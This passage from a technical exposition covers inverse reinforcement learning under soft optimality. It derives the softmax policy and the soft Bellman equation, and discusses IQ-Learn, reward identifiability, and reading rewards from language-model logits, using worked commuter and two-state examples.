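The probabilities must add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier η to that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

Q(s,a) − λ log p(a) − λ − η = 0.

Only the first two terms vary between actions, so p(a) must be proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). This gives the softmax formula:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a')/λ).

To find the value of the state, define V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so that Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

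V(s) − λ Σ p(a) log[p(a)/π(a|s)].

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from π. It is zero when p = π and positive otherwise, so only the softmax policy attains the maximum, which is V(s).

For the commuter at home, with Q-values of 6.1 and 4.4 and λ = 1.23, we can compare three policies:

| Train / bicycle | Expected Q | λ × entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 6.10 | 0 | 6.10 |
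| 80 / 20 | 5.76 | 0.61 | 6.37 |
| 50 / 50 | 5.25 | 0.85 | 6.10 |

Cycling one day in five costs the commuter 0.34 in expected reward and earns an entropy bonus of 0.61.

In a problem with many steps, the Q-values themselves depend on what the agent does later. The value of the next state must now include future entropy bonuses, so

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with V(s') = λ log Σ exp(Q(s',a')/λ).

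This is the soft Bellman equation. Unlike the path formula, it takes the ordinary average of V over the possible next states, so the agent cannot influence which one follows once it has chosen an action.

The equation has exactly one solution. If the largest difference between two candidate Q-functions is d, their log-sums also differ by at most d, because raising every Q-value in a state by d raises the log-sum by exactly d. After averaging over next states and multiplying by γ, the right-hand sides differ by at most γd. If both candidates were solutions, d could be no larger than γd, so d would have to be zero because γ is less than 1. By the same argument, applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the solution. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 rounds.

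The derivation also shows when the path formula is correct. If transitions are deterministic, a soft-optimal agent follows a path with probability exp(Σ[r + γV(s') − V(s)]/λ), where the sum runs over the steps of the path. Without discounting, every V except the first cancels, which leaves the path formula. With discounting, the V terms don't cancel, and Cao and colleagues point out that using the path formula then amounts to assuming that V is the same everywhere, as it would be for a demonstrator who ignores the future.

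### Shocks or entropy

The soft Bellman equation with λ = 1 is the equation Rust solved for bus engines. An agent who maximises reward plus mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale λ has the same Q-function and policy as an agent who maximises reward plus λ times entropy. Kang proves this for λ = 1, and measuring rewards in units of λ extends the result to any scale. If the shocks have a different mean, every Q-value shifts by the same constant and the policy stays the same.

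No record of states and actions can therefore show whether the demonstrator's choices vary because of shocks or mistakes, but the answer can affect what would be good for the demonstrator. Suppose someone takes away the commuter's bicycle. If the commuter cycled because of shocks, such as a train strike, losing the bicycle reduces the average payoff from 6.37 to 6.10. Gleave and Toyer instead describe the entropy bonus as a way to model random mistakes. If the commuter cycled by mistake, losing the bicycle raises the average payoff from 5.76 to 6.10. An observer can infer the same rewards in both cases, so those rewards alone don't determine whether taking the bicycle away would help the commuter.

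### Two policies with the same name

Researchers often call both the soft-optimal policy and the Boltzmann policy over Q\* "Boltzmann-rational". Both exponentiate Q-values, but Q\* is the value when every later choice is optimal, while the soft Q-function includes the entropy bonuses from later choices. For the commuter, the two policies are the same because no choices remain after the trip to work.

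They differ in the following problem. Every reward is zero and γ = 0.9. In the first state, action L leads to a state with three actions, and action R leads to a state with one. Those four actions all lead to the same terminal state.

Every Q\*-value is zero, so the Boltzmann policy over Q\* chooses L and R equally often. The soft value of the state after L is λ log(1 + 1 + 1) = λ log 3, and that of the state after R is λ log 1 = 0. Therefore

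Q(L) − Q(R) = 0.9 × λ log 3 = 0.989λ,

and the soft-optimal agent chooses L with probability 3^0.9 / (3^0.9 + 1), or 73%. The temperature cancels, so the split is 73/27 at every λ. Without discounting it would be 75/25, since three of the four paths go through L.

An observer who uses the wrong model will infer preferences that don't exist. If the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann policy over Q\* and the observer assumes soft optimality, the observer will infer from a 50/50 split that L carries a penalty of 0.99λ. If the two models are swapped, the observer will infer from a 73/27 split that whatever L leads to has an advantage of 0.99λ.

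Ziebart and colleagues saw the dependence on branching as a defect of the Boltzmann policy over Q\*. The soft-optimal policy has a related weakness, because it depends on how the analyst counts actions. A preference for L may be reasonable if the three actions after it are real opportunities, but if they are one action with three labels, the preference comes from the labelling, as it did when the commuter acquired a second bicycle.

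Neither policy describes an agent who allows for its own future mistakes. Q\* is the value of an action if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards. Adding an action always raises the soft value of a state, even if that action is to walk off a cliff. A person who knows that they sometimes stumble would keep away from the edge, and with either model we would wrongly infer that they find less reward there.

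### What the justifications support

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey appealed to the physicist E. T. Jaynes's 1957 principle that we should use the "least committed" distribution consistent with what we know, meaning the one with the highest entropy. They supported this choice with a theorem about an observer who knows only the demonstrator's average features and must predict its actions. If each prediction is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action taken, the policy with maximum causal entropy has the lowest worst-case score.

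This is a good reason to use the soft-optimal policy for prediction when data are limited, but it provides much less support for reward inference. If the observer already knows the policy exactly, there are no distributions left to choose between. Inferring the Q-function from the policy then depends entirely on the claim that the demonstrator trades reward against entropy, or behaves as if it did.

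Performing as well as the demonstrations also isn't evidence that the inferred weights are correct, because matching the demonstrations' average features guarantees equal performance whatever the true weights are. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five flawed demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover, and trained one controller with their method and another with a maximum-margin method. Judged by the true cost, their controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, while the maximum-margin controller performed poorly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal.

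Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justified Boltzmann choice in terms of the demonstrator's behaviour. They considered a satisficing agent, whose choices have an average reward within ε of the best, and showed that the maximum-entropy distribution over its choices is the Boltzmann distribution. A larger ε corresponds to a higher temperature. The commuter falls short of the best reward by an average of 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34, which corresponds to λ = 1.23.

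The average shortfall alone doesn't imply random choice, since a commuter who cycles every Monday has the same shortfall. Deriving the formula requires applying maximum entropy again. A constant tolerance also doesn't imply a constant temperature. If the train were better by 17 instead of 1.7, a commuter who still accepted an average shortfall of 0.34 would cycle on 2% of days, which corresponds to λ = 4.4. With λ fixed at 1.23, the commuter would cycle about one day in a million.

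The argument also does not specify what the agent chooses between. Jeon, Milli and Dragan apply the formula to whole trajectories, which gives the 2008 path formula. They also mention a variant for single actions valued by Q\*, which gives Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood.

All these arguments assume that the demonstrator isn't acting for the observer's benefit. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Showing versus Doing*, where people moved through a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one if a partner who watched their moves could work out where it was. For the two goals that the choice of route could make clearer, participants showing the goal to a partner took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those only trying to reach it. In a second experiment,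 with coloured tiles that were either safe or carried a penalty, people who were showing made detours over the safe colours and walked in loops. An observer using a Boltzmann model would have to attribute those detours to noise or to a liking for the tiles.

### Whether the entropy has to be Shannon's

Claude Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is one of several measures of randomness. In 2019 Geist and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a general penalty Ω(p) on the agent's action probabilities. If Ω is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, the agent has exactly one optimal policy, as it does with Shannon entropy. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jeon, Su and colleagues used this framework to infer rewards.

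The one-state derivation carries over. The agent maximises Σ p(a)Q(s,a) − Ω(p), and for every action it takes with positive probability, the derivative condition is

Q(s,a) = ∂Ω/∂p(a) + η(s).

If every action has positive probability, the Q-values in a state equal the gradient of Ω at the observed policy plus one unknown constant. Strict convexity, a slightly weaker condition, is enough. Shannon entropy corresponds to Ω = λ Σ p log p, whose gradient is λ log p + λ, so the general condition reproduces the logit inversion.

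*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that a different regulariser changes the recovered reward but not the conditions under which an observer can recover it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers relative entropy, which penalises departures from a reference policy instead of rewarding randomness itself. If the reference policy is uniform, a state with three worthless actions has the same value as a state with one, and the 73/27 split in the earlier example becomes 50/50.

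The claim about recoverability holds only if the agent uses every action, and some regularisers produce agents that don't. The Tsallis entropies are a family with an index q, and Shannon entropy is the limit as q approaches 1. For q = 2, the penalty is Ω(p) = (λ/2)(Σ p² − 1) and its gradient is λp. Between two actions that the agent uses, the gap in value is

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ[π(a|s) − π(b|s)].

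This gap cannot exceed λ. If the train is better than the bicycle by more than λ, the commuter never cycles. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies q = ½ alongside Shannon entropy. With q = ½, the gradient becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the agent uses every action. The table gives the inferred gap between train and bicycle under each regulariser, as a multiple of the gap at 80%.

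| Days by train | Tsallis, q = 2 | Shannon | Tsallis, q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.08 |
| 99% | 1.63 | 3.31 | 8.05 |
| 99.9% | 1.66 | 4.98 | 27.4 |
| 100% | at least 1.67 | no finite gap | no finite gap |

These differences are much larger than those between Gumbel and normal shocks. At 99.9%, the inferred preference for the train varies by a factor of 16 across the three regularisers, although all three fit the observed frequencies exactly.

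In the last row, sparse behaviour brings back the inequalities of exact optimality. For an unused action, the derivative condition becomes

Q(s,a) ≤ ∂Ω/∂p(a) + η(s).

With q = 2 and a known λ, an observer who never sees the commuter cycling learns that the train is better by at least λ. Under exact optimality, the observer would learn only that the gap is at least zero. Neither case gives an upper bound. If λ = 1, for example, a gap of 17 would produce the same behaviour as the commuter's true gap of 1.7.

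Jeon, Su and colleagues give a formula that computes the reward from only Ω and its gradient at the demonstrator's policy, and it assigns a reward even to actions the demonstrator never takes. With q = 2 and λ = 1, the bicycle's reward is 1 below the train's, the smallest gap consistent with the commuter's behaviour. An agent trained on this reward would reproduce the commuter's choices perfectly, but a larger gap would work equally well, so the bicycle's reward is a convention, like Ng and Russell's maximum margin.

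## Learning a soft Q-function from demonstrations and reading the reward off it, 2017 to 2026

Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly requires a table with a number for every pair of state and action, which is impossible when a state is a camera image or the position of a robot's joints. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network. Their method, soft Q-learning, trains the network on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, the reward r it earned and the next state s'. The method estimates the soft value V(s') from the network's current Q-values and moves Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s').

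When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the sum over actions in V(s') becomes an integral that is too hard to compute exactly. Soft actor-critic, published a year later, trains a second network to represent the policy.

Demonstrations contain transitions but not rewards. An observer can rearrange the soft Bellman equation to give r in terms of Q, but still needs a way to train the Q-network without rewards.

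### The inverse soft Bellman operator

For any policy π and Q-function Q, let

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)].

This is the expected Q-value in state s plus λ times the entropy of the policy there. The inverse soft Bellman operator T^π turns Q into a reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V^π(s').

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty et al., 2021) defines the inverse soft Bellman operator with the temperature λ set to 1, and *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) includes the temperature explicitly. If π is the soft-optimal policy for Q, then V^π equals V, and the operator gives the reward r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

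The entropy term matters even in very simple problems. In the earlier example where action L leads to three worthless actions, the soft Q-value of L is 0.989λ. Subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state, 0.9 × λ log 3, gives the true reward of zero. An observer who assumed exact optimality would subtract the discounted maximum, which is zero, and wrongly infer a reward of 0.989λ.

For a fixed policy that gives every action positive probability, the operator is one-to-one: each Q-function produces a different reward, and every reward comes from some Q-function. To prove this, let M be the matrix that averages over the next state and the next action, so that

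(Mx)(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) Σ π(a'|s') x(s',a').

The operator is then r = Q − γM(Q − λ log π). Writing U for Q − λ log π turns this into

r − λ log π = (I − γM)U.

Averaging can't produce a number larger in size than the largest one averaged. If (I − γM)U were zero, U would equal γMU, so its largest entry would be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if U is zero. The matrix I − γM therefore has an inverse, and each reward has exactly one Q-function:

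Q = λ log π + (I − γM)⁻¹(r − λ log π).

The proof pairs every Q-function with a reward, including Q-functions for which π isn't soft-optimal, so it doesn't show that a policy determines the reward. Even among the Q-functions for which π is soft-optimal, the Q-values in each state are fixed only up to an added constant.

### How IQ-Learn removes the search over policies

Garg and colleagues started from a contest between the demonstrator and a rival. For a given reward, the rival is the policy with the highest reward plus entropy bonus. The observer looks for the reward under which the demonstrator does best relative to this rival:

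maximise over r, minimise over π: E_D[r] − E_π[r] − λH(π) − ψ(r).

Here E_D averages over the states and actions the demonstrator visits, and E_π averages over those the rival policy π visits. Both weight a visit at step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ. H(π) is the average entropy of π under the same weights, and ψ is a penalty on the reward. Earlier methods such as GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon, 2016) trained the reward and the policy against each other, which is often unstable.

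Because T^π is one-to-one, Garg and colleagues could replace the search over rewards with a search over Q-functions. The rival's score then simplifies. On average, its reward plus entropy bonus at each step equals V^π(s) − γV^π(s'), so the terms from successive steps cancel and only the starting state s₀ remains. The problem becomes

E_D[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s')] − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)] − ψ.

For a fixed Q, the softmax policy maximises V^π in every state, as the derivation of the soft-optimal policy showed. Since V^π appears only with minus signs in the first two terms, the softmax policy is also the rival policy that minimises them. No search for the rival is needed, so only the maximisation over Q remains.

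For the penalty, Garg and colleagues mostly used the average of r²/(4c) over the demonstrator's visits, where a larger c means a weaker penalty. This choice makes the method match the two sets of visits by χ² divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions. The final objective is

J(Q) = E_D[r_Q − r_Q²/(4c)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

Without the penalty, J is concave and so has no separate local peaks, because the log-sum V is convex in Q and appears only with a minus sign. The penalty complicates this because r − r²/(4c) starts to fall once r exceeds 2c. Garg and colleagues handled this by showing that the best reward for any policy never lies in the falling region. Their guarantee assumes that each Q-value can vary independently, so it doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network.

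After training, r_Q is the inferred reward. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the observer can compute r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s') from a single recorded transition, which equals r_Q(s,a) on average. Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to add the method to existing soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic programs.

### How well it imitates

The table shows scores on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where each method learns to control a simulated body from one demonstration. ValueDICE is an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but still trains it against an adversary.

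| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

With 20 demonstrations of Atari video games, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong against the demonstrator's 21, and 320 on Breakout against 376. It was further behind on BeamRider (3,025 against 4,295) and ahead on Qbert (12,940 against 11,496).

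IQ-Learn's Humanoid result may be fragile. Karimi and Ebadzadeh ran the official IQ-Learn code with three and with ten demonstrations, and it failed to reach the demonstrator's level on Humanoid both times. They were testing a rival method of their own, but they found IQ-Learn to be the only competitive alternative to it on the other three MuJoCo tasks.

### What a correlation of 0.99 can show

Garg and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with the true rewards from the simulated tasks. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper, 0.99 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, GAIL reached 0.90, and SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to demonstrated actions and 0 to the learner's own, reached 0.72.

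A correlation doesn't change when all the inferred rewards are multiplied by ten. Behaviour determines only the ratio of reward to temperature, so an observer who assumed a temperature ten times too high could infer rewards ten times too large and still get a correlation of 0.99.

The Hopper figure also compares total rewards for whole episodes. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step barely changes these totals, because the terms from successive steps mostly cancel. In discounted totals, only the terms for the first and last states remain. Two reward functions can therefore give similar totals for each episode while crediting different actions.

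The theory sets λ = 1, but the experiments used much smaller values. Garg and colleagues reported that the standard settings worked well "except for tuning the entropy regularization". They used a weight of 0.01 on MuJoCo, 0.01 or 0.001 on the smaller tasks depending on the environment, and 0.001 or 0.0001 on Atari.

They chose weights that worked well in training, so the weights aren't estimates of the demonstrators' temperatures. For the Atari games and the smaller tasks, the demonstrators were deep Q-networks, which learn ordinary Q-values with no entropy bonus, so they had no temperature in the sense the model requires.

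### What the penalty chooses

Kang objects that IQ-Learn's data don't select the reward it returns. Suppose we add a function Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s. The policy stays the same, V(s) rises by Φ(s), and the reward changes by

Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s').

Averaged over the demonstrator's visits, these changes cancel from one step to the next and leave (1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)]. The other term of the objective, −(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], falls by the same amount, so without the penalty the objective is the same for every Φ.

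Kang's calculation also shows what the unpenalised objective measures. With the temperature written out,

E_D[r_Q] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] = E_D[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = λ E_D[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q. Maximising this means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrator's actions the highest probability. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, which fits a policy to the recorded actions and ignores where they lead.

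Garg and colleagues proved that their penalised problem has a unique solution. Their proof assumes a strongly convex penalty, which selects one reward among those that otherwise score equally. The result is therefore compatible with Kang's objection that the data would have supported other rewards. Ng and Russell's maximum margin also narrowed the possible rewards by convention.

We can calculate what the penalty chooses for the commuter. At the best Q, setting the derivative of J to zero gives

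r(s,a) = 2c [1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_D(s,a)],

where ρ and ρ_D are the frequencies, with the same discounting, at which the learner and the demonstrator visit s and take a. If the learner matched the demonstrator exactly, every inferred reward would be zero, and a soft-optimal learner with no rewards would choose at random. The solution is therefore a compromise in which the learner imitates imperfectly.

The table gives the solutions for the commuter, with unlimited data, the correct λ of 1.23 and no rewards after work. The squared Hellinger row uses another penalty that Garg and colleagues tested. (Both penalties act on the absolute size of rewards, so the answers would also change with λ.)

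| | Train | Bicycle | On time | Late | Days by train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −2 | −1 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| χ² penalty, c = 1 | 0.21 | −0.83 | 0.06 | −0.31 | 72% |
| χ² penalty, c growing without limit | 0.31 | −1.24 | 0.09 | −0.47 | 80% |
| Squared Hellinger penalty | 0.15 | −0.29 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 60% |

All three solutions describe someone who likes trains, dislikes cycling and barely cares about punctuality. As the χ² penalty weakens, imitation becomes perfect, but the learned reward approaches the one with the smallest average square that still produces the 80/20 split, which is not the true reward. The train improves the chance of arriving on time by only 0.3, so rewards for punctuality would have to be large to produce that split. Rewards based on a taste for trains can be smaller, and so incur a lower penalty.

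The difference matters if the timetable changes. Under the slower timetable, on which the train is punctual only half the time, the commuter would take it on 18% of days, but the reward in the third row predicts 77%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to transfer to a new environment.

Imitation scores don't help in choosing a penalty. When Garg and colleagues compared penalties on LunarLander, the χ², squared Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon versions imitated about equally well, although each computes rewards with a different formula.

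The penalty can still help with imitation. Kang's identity assumes the demonstrator's exact visit frequencies, but a few demonstrations give only a rough estimate of them. Garg and colleagues built an environment in which the single demonstration never enters a state that the learner sometimes reaches by chance. Behavioural cloning had no example to copy in that state and averaged 54 points out of 100. IQ-Learn could interact with the environment, so it learned which action led back to demonstrated states and averaged 100. On Hopper with ten demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 1,345 and IQ-Learn 3,529.

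Squaring the inferred reward causes a further problem when transitions are random. V(s') should be averaged over the possible next states before squaring, but a recorded transition contains only one next state. Kang shows that squaring errors computed from single transitions adds γ² times the variance of V(s'), and a penalty on the squared reward gains the same term if it is computed this way. The commuter's true reward for cycling is −1, with a square of 1. The reward computed from a single trip is −4.6 after a punctual arrival and 4.4 after a late one, and the average square is 20.4. The penalty would then count against actions with unpredictable results, however small their rewards.

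Kang recommends replacing the penalty with outside knowledge of one action's reward in every state, as Magnac and Thesmar did. The method, GLADIUS, trains Q to give the observed actions high probability and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the action whose reward is known. A second network estimates the average of V(s') over next states, which removes the extra variance.

### Language-model logits as soft Q-values

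A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token it computes a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If we treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, the model's policy has the same form as a soft-optimal agent's. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the observer knows the transitions exactly.

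Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, concluded that any language model's logits are the soft Q-function for some reward, with λ equal to the temperature setting used to generate text. Researchers normally analyse language models without discounting, so the earlier proof, which needs γ < 1, doesn't apply. Rafailov and colleagues proved a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and soft Q-functions for this case too. Their proof relies on every response ending, because no value remains after the last token and we can work out the rewards backwards from there.

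Their main interest was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of responses that people have compared. It rewards the model for producing preferred responses and penalises it, with weight λ, for departing from a reference model π_ref. The soft Bellman equation then gains a term, λ log π_ref(a|s), and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s').

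The last two terms are potential shaping, so Rafailov and colleagues used the first as the reward for each token. The engineer chooses λ before training, so nobody needs to infer it from behaviour. The evidence about the reward comes from people's comparisons rather than demonstrations.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. In one example, they inflated a salary and a job title in a correct summary, and the token rewards identified both errors. This was a qualitative check on selected examples. They also used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones by 10–15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered that rate, which they interpreted as over-optimising an imperfect reward.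 *Inverse-Q* (2024) extends DPO's techniques to train models token by token without a separate reward model.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, went further and extracted a reward from a model's logits with no additional training. They used IQ-Learn's objective without the penalty. As Kang's identity shows, maximising it means giving the demonstrator's actions the highest possible probability, and when the actions are tokens, that is exactly how developers train language models to predict text. Li and colleagues therefore treated the logits as a soft Q-function and applied the inverse operator:

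r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

Without the penalty, Φ is undetermined. If we add 5 to every logit at one point in a response, the probabilities stay the same, but the reward for the token chosen there rises by 5 and the reward for the token before it falls by 5. The rewards of individual tokens therefore depend partly on constants that training on text doesn't determine.

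Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing whole responses. Adding up the rewards over a response gives

λ log π(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term, so the one with the higher reward is the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. Li and colleagues left the temperature λ as a symbol rather than estimating it. For a model with given probabilities, λ scales the difference in reward between two responses but doesn't change which reward is higher, so a wrong temperature wouldn't have affected their accuracy tests.

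### Text from writers who aren't soft-optimal

The calculation works for any source of text. If every token has positive probability, we can set Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s), and the softmax of Q at temperature λ reproduces those probabilities for whatever λ we choose. Some reward therefore makes the combined policy soft-optimal even if the text comes from careless writers, or from thousands of people with conflicting aims, and none of them was pursuing that reward. So fitting the text well is not evidence that the writers traded reward against entropy.

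Li and colleagues assumed a soft-optimal writer when they proved that the extracted reward is accurate. Suppose a response has H tokens, and the model's log-probability for any token in any context is within ε of the writer's. They showed that the predicted probability of preferring one response to another is off by at most λHε/2. With λ = 1 and a response of 1,000 tokens, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002, since probabilities can't differ by more than 1. They also acknowledged that even perfect knowledge of the writer's policy wouldn't reveal the true reward.

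They tested the extracted reward on RM-Bench, which contains pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Using a 7-billion-parameter model, they picked the better response 70.2% of the time. The best method that prompts the same model to act as a judge reached 64.6%, and the best of four reward models trained on preferences reached 70.1%. The published averages for the untrained methods don't match their scores by subject, but the ranking is the same either way. The extracted reward's accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The trained reward models also did poorly on code.

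*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that rewards computed from a model's own probabilities tend to generalise worse than rewards computed by a separate output layer, especially to unfamiliar data, when both kinds are trained on the same preference data. This is a reason for caution about rewards computed from probabilities, but it isn't a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, which involves no such training.

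Li and colleagues also used the extracted reward to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model further. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4). The formula for the total reward suggests why this could help. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the learner's best policy would be the original model, but without the bonus, its best policy is always to give the most probable response. We would therefore expect this improvement if the model's most probable answers were better than its typical ones, whatever reward the original writers had in mind.

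The extracted reward also depends on the instructions the model receives. Li and colleagues told the model to answer for an academic, business, literary or entertainment audience, and tested each version on preferences from all four fields. The academic version chose the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs and 52.6% of entertainment pairs. The entertainment version chose it in 72.1% of entertainment pairs but only 30.4% of academic ones. The same logit function thus gave opposite rankings under different instructions, so any description of whose reward it represents has to include the instructions.

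## What soft optimality still leaves undetermined

The free function Φ in IQ-Learn and the arbitrary constants in a language model's logits are instances of a general result from Cao and colleagues. They worked out which rewards are still possible when an observer knows the demonstrator's policy, the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature exactly.

### All the rewards that fit a policy

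Take a policy π that gives every action positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is soft-optimal and v is the soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

To prove this, start from a reward of this form and guess that its soft value is v. The soft Q-function is the reward plus the discounted average of v, so the last term cancels and leaves

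Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s).

The log-sum of these Q-values is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The guess therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the softmax of Q is π. (Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by applying Jensen's inequality in the states where the gap between the guess and the true soft value is smallest and largest.)

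Conversely, suppose π is soft-optimal for some reward with soft value V. Then Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s), and subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives the same formula with v = V. The formula therefore gives every reward compatible with π.

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to infer. In the economists' models, choice probabilities left n unknowns, which are the values v(s). When researchers say that behaviour fixes the Q-function "up to a constant", they mean a separate constant for each state. Adding the same constant c in every state raises every reward by (1 − γ)c, which is harmless, but constants that differ between states change the relative sizes of the rewards.

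Adding a constant Φ(s) to every Q-value in state s doesn't affect choices within that state, but it does affect the inferred rewards. As with IQ-Learn, the reward changes by Φ(s) minus the discounted average of Φ(s') over next states s', which is known as potential shaping. An observer who overestimates the value of a state will therefore infer that actions leading there need less immediate reward to explain how often they are chosen.

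*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result back to Magnac and Thesmar's work on discrete choice. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on any set of states and actions that the demonstrator has zero probability of visiting.

### Two states, one policy, many rewards

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the demonstrator in the same state, and moving always takes it to the other one. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The demonstrator stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The table shows the formula's results for two choices of v.

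| Reward | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | log 0.8 = −0.223 | −0.223 + 2 − 1 = 0.777 |
| Move from A | log 0.2 = −1.609 | −1.609 + 2 − 0 = 0.391 |
| Stay in B | log 0.5 = −0.693 | −0.693 + 0 − 0 = −0.693 |
| Move from B | log 0.5 = −0.693 | −0.693 + 0 − 1 = −1.693 |

In the first column, both states have a soft value of zero, so the Q-values equal the rewards, and exponentiating them gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in A and 0.5 and 0.5 in B. In the second column, the Q-values in A are 0.777 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.777 for staying and 0.391 for moving. Their exponentials are 5.91 and 1.48, which again give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the log of their sum is 2, which matches the soft value of A. In B, the Q-values are −0.693 for staying and −1.693 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.693 for moving, so the demonstrator again chooses each half the time.

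The two rewards describe different preferences. Under the first, both actions in B give the same immediate reward. Under the second, moving from B gives 1 less immediate reward than staying, and the demonstrator moves half the time only because A has a higher value than B. If v(A) is 4 instead of 2, moving from A has a higher immediate reward than staying there (2.391 against 1.777), even though the demonstrator stays 80% of the time.

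Some comparisons between plans are still possible. Staying in A forever earns twice the reward for staying there once, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Moving to B and staying there earns the reward for moving from A plus the reward for staying in B. The first plan is better by 1.856 under both columns. Van der Laan and colleagues proved that, in general, every compatible reward gives the same difference in total reward between any two policies, provided that the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

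They also showed that an observer can predict behaviour after some options disappear. If the demonstrator can no longer stay in B, for example, then under every compatible reward it will stay 85% of the time when it is in A, up from 80%.

Changing where an action leads is different. Suppose the way out of B is blocked, so that both actions keep the demonstrator in B. Its choice there then depends only on the immediate rewards, and the formula gives

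r(B, stay) − r(B, move) = 0.5 × [v(A) − v(B)].

The original behaviour puts no limit on this difference. The rewards in the first column predict that the demonstrator will choose "stay" 50% of the time, and those in the second predict 73%. We could get any probability strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing other values of v.

### Why one environment can't refute the assumption

The formula works for every policy with positive probabilities, every positive temperature and every discount factor below 1. If we assume λ = 10 in the example and keep v = 0, the rewards become ten times larger and the policy stays the same. If the rewards are unrestricted, therefore, no amount of data from a single environment can refute soft optimality or an assumed temperature.

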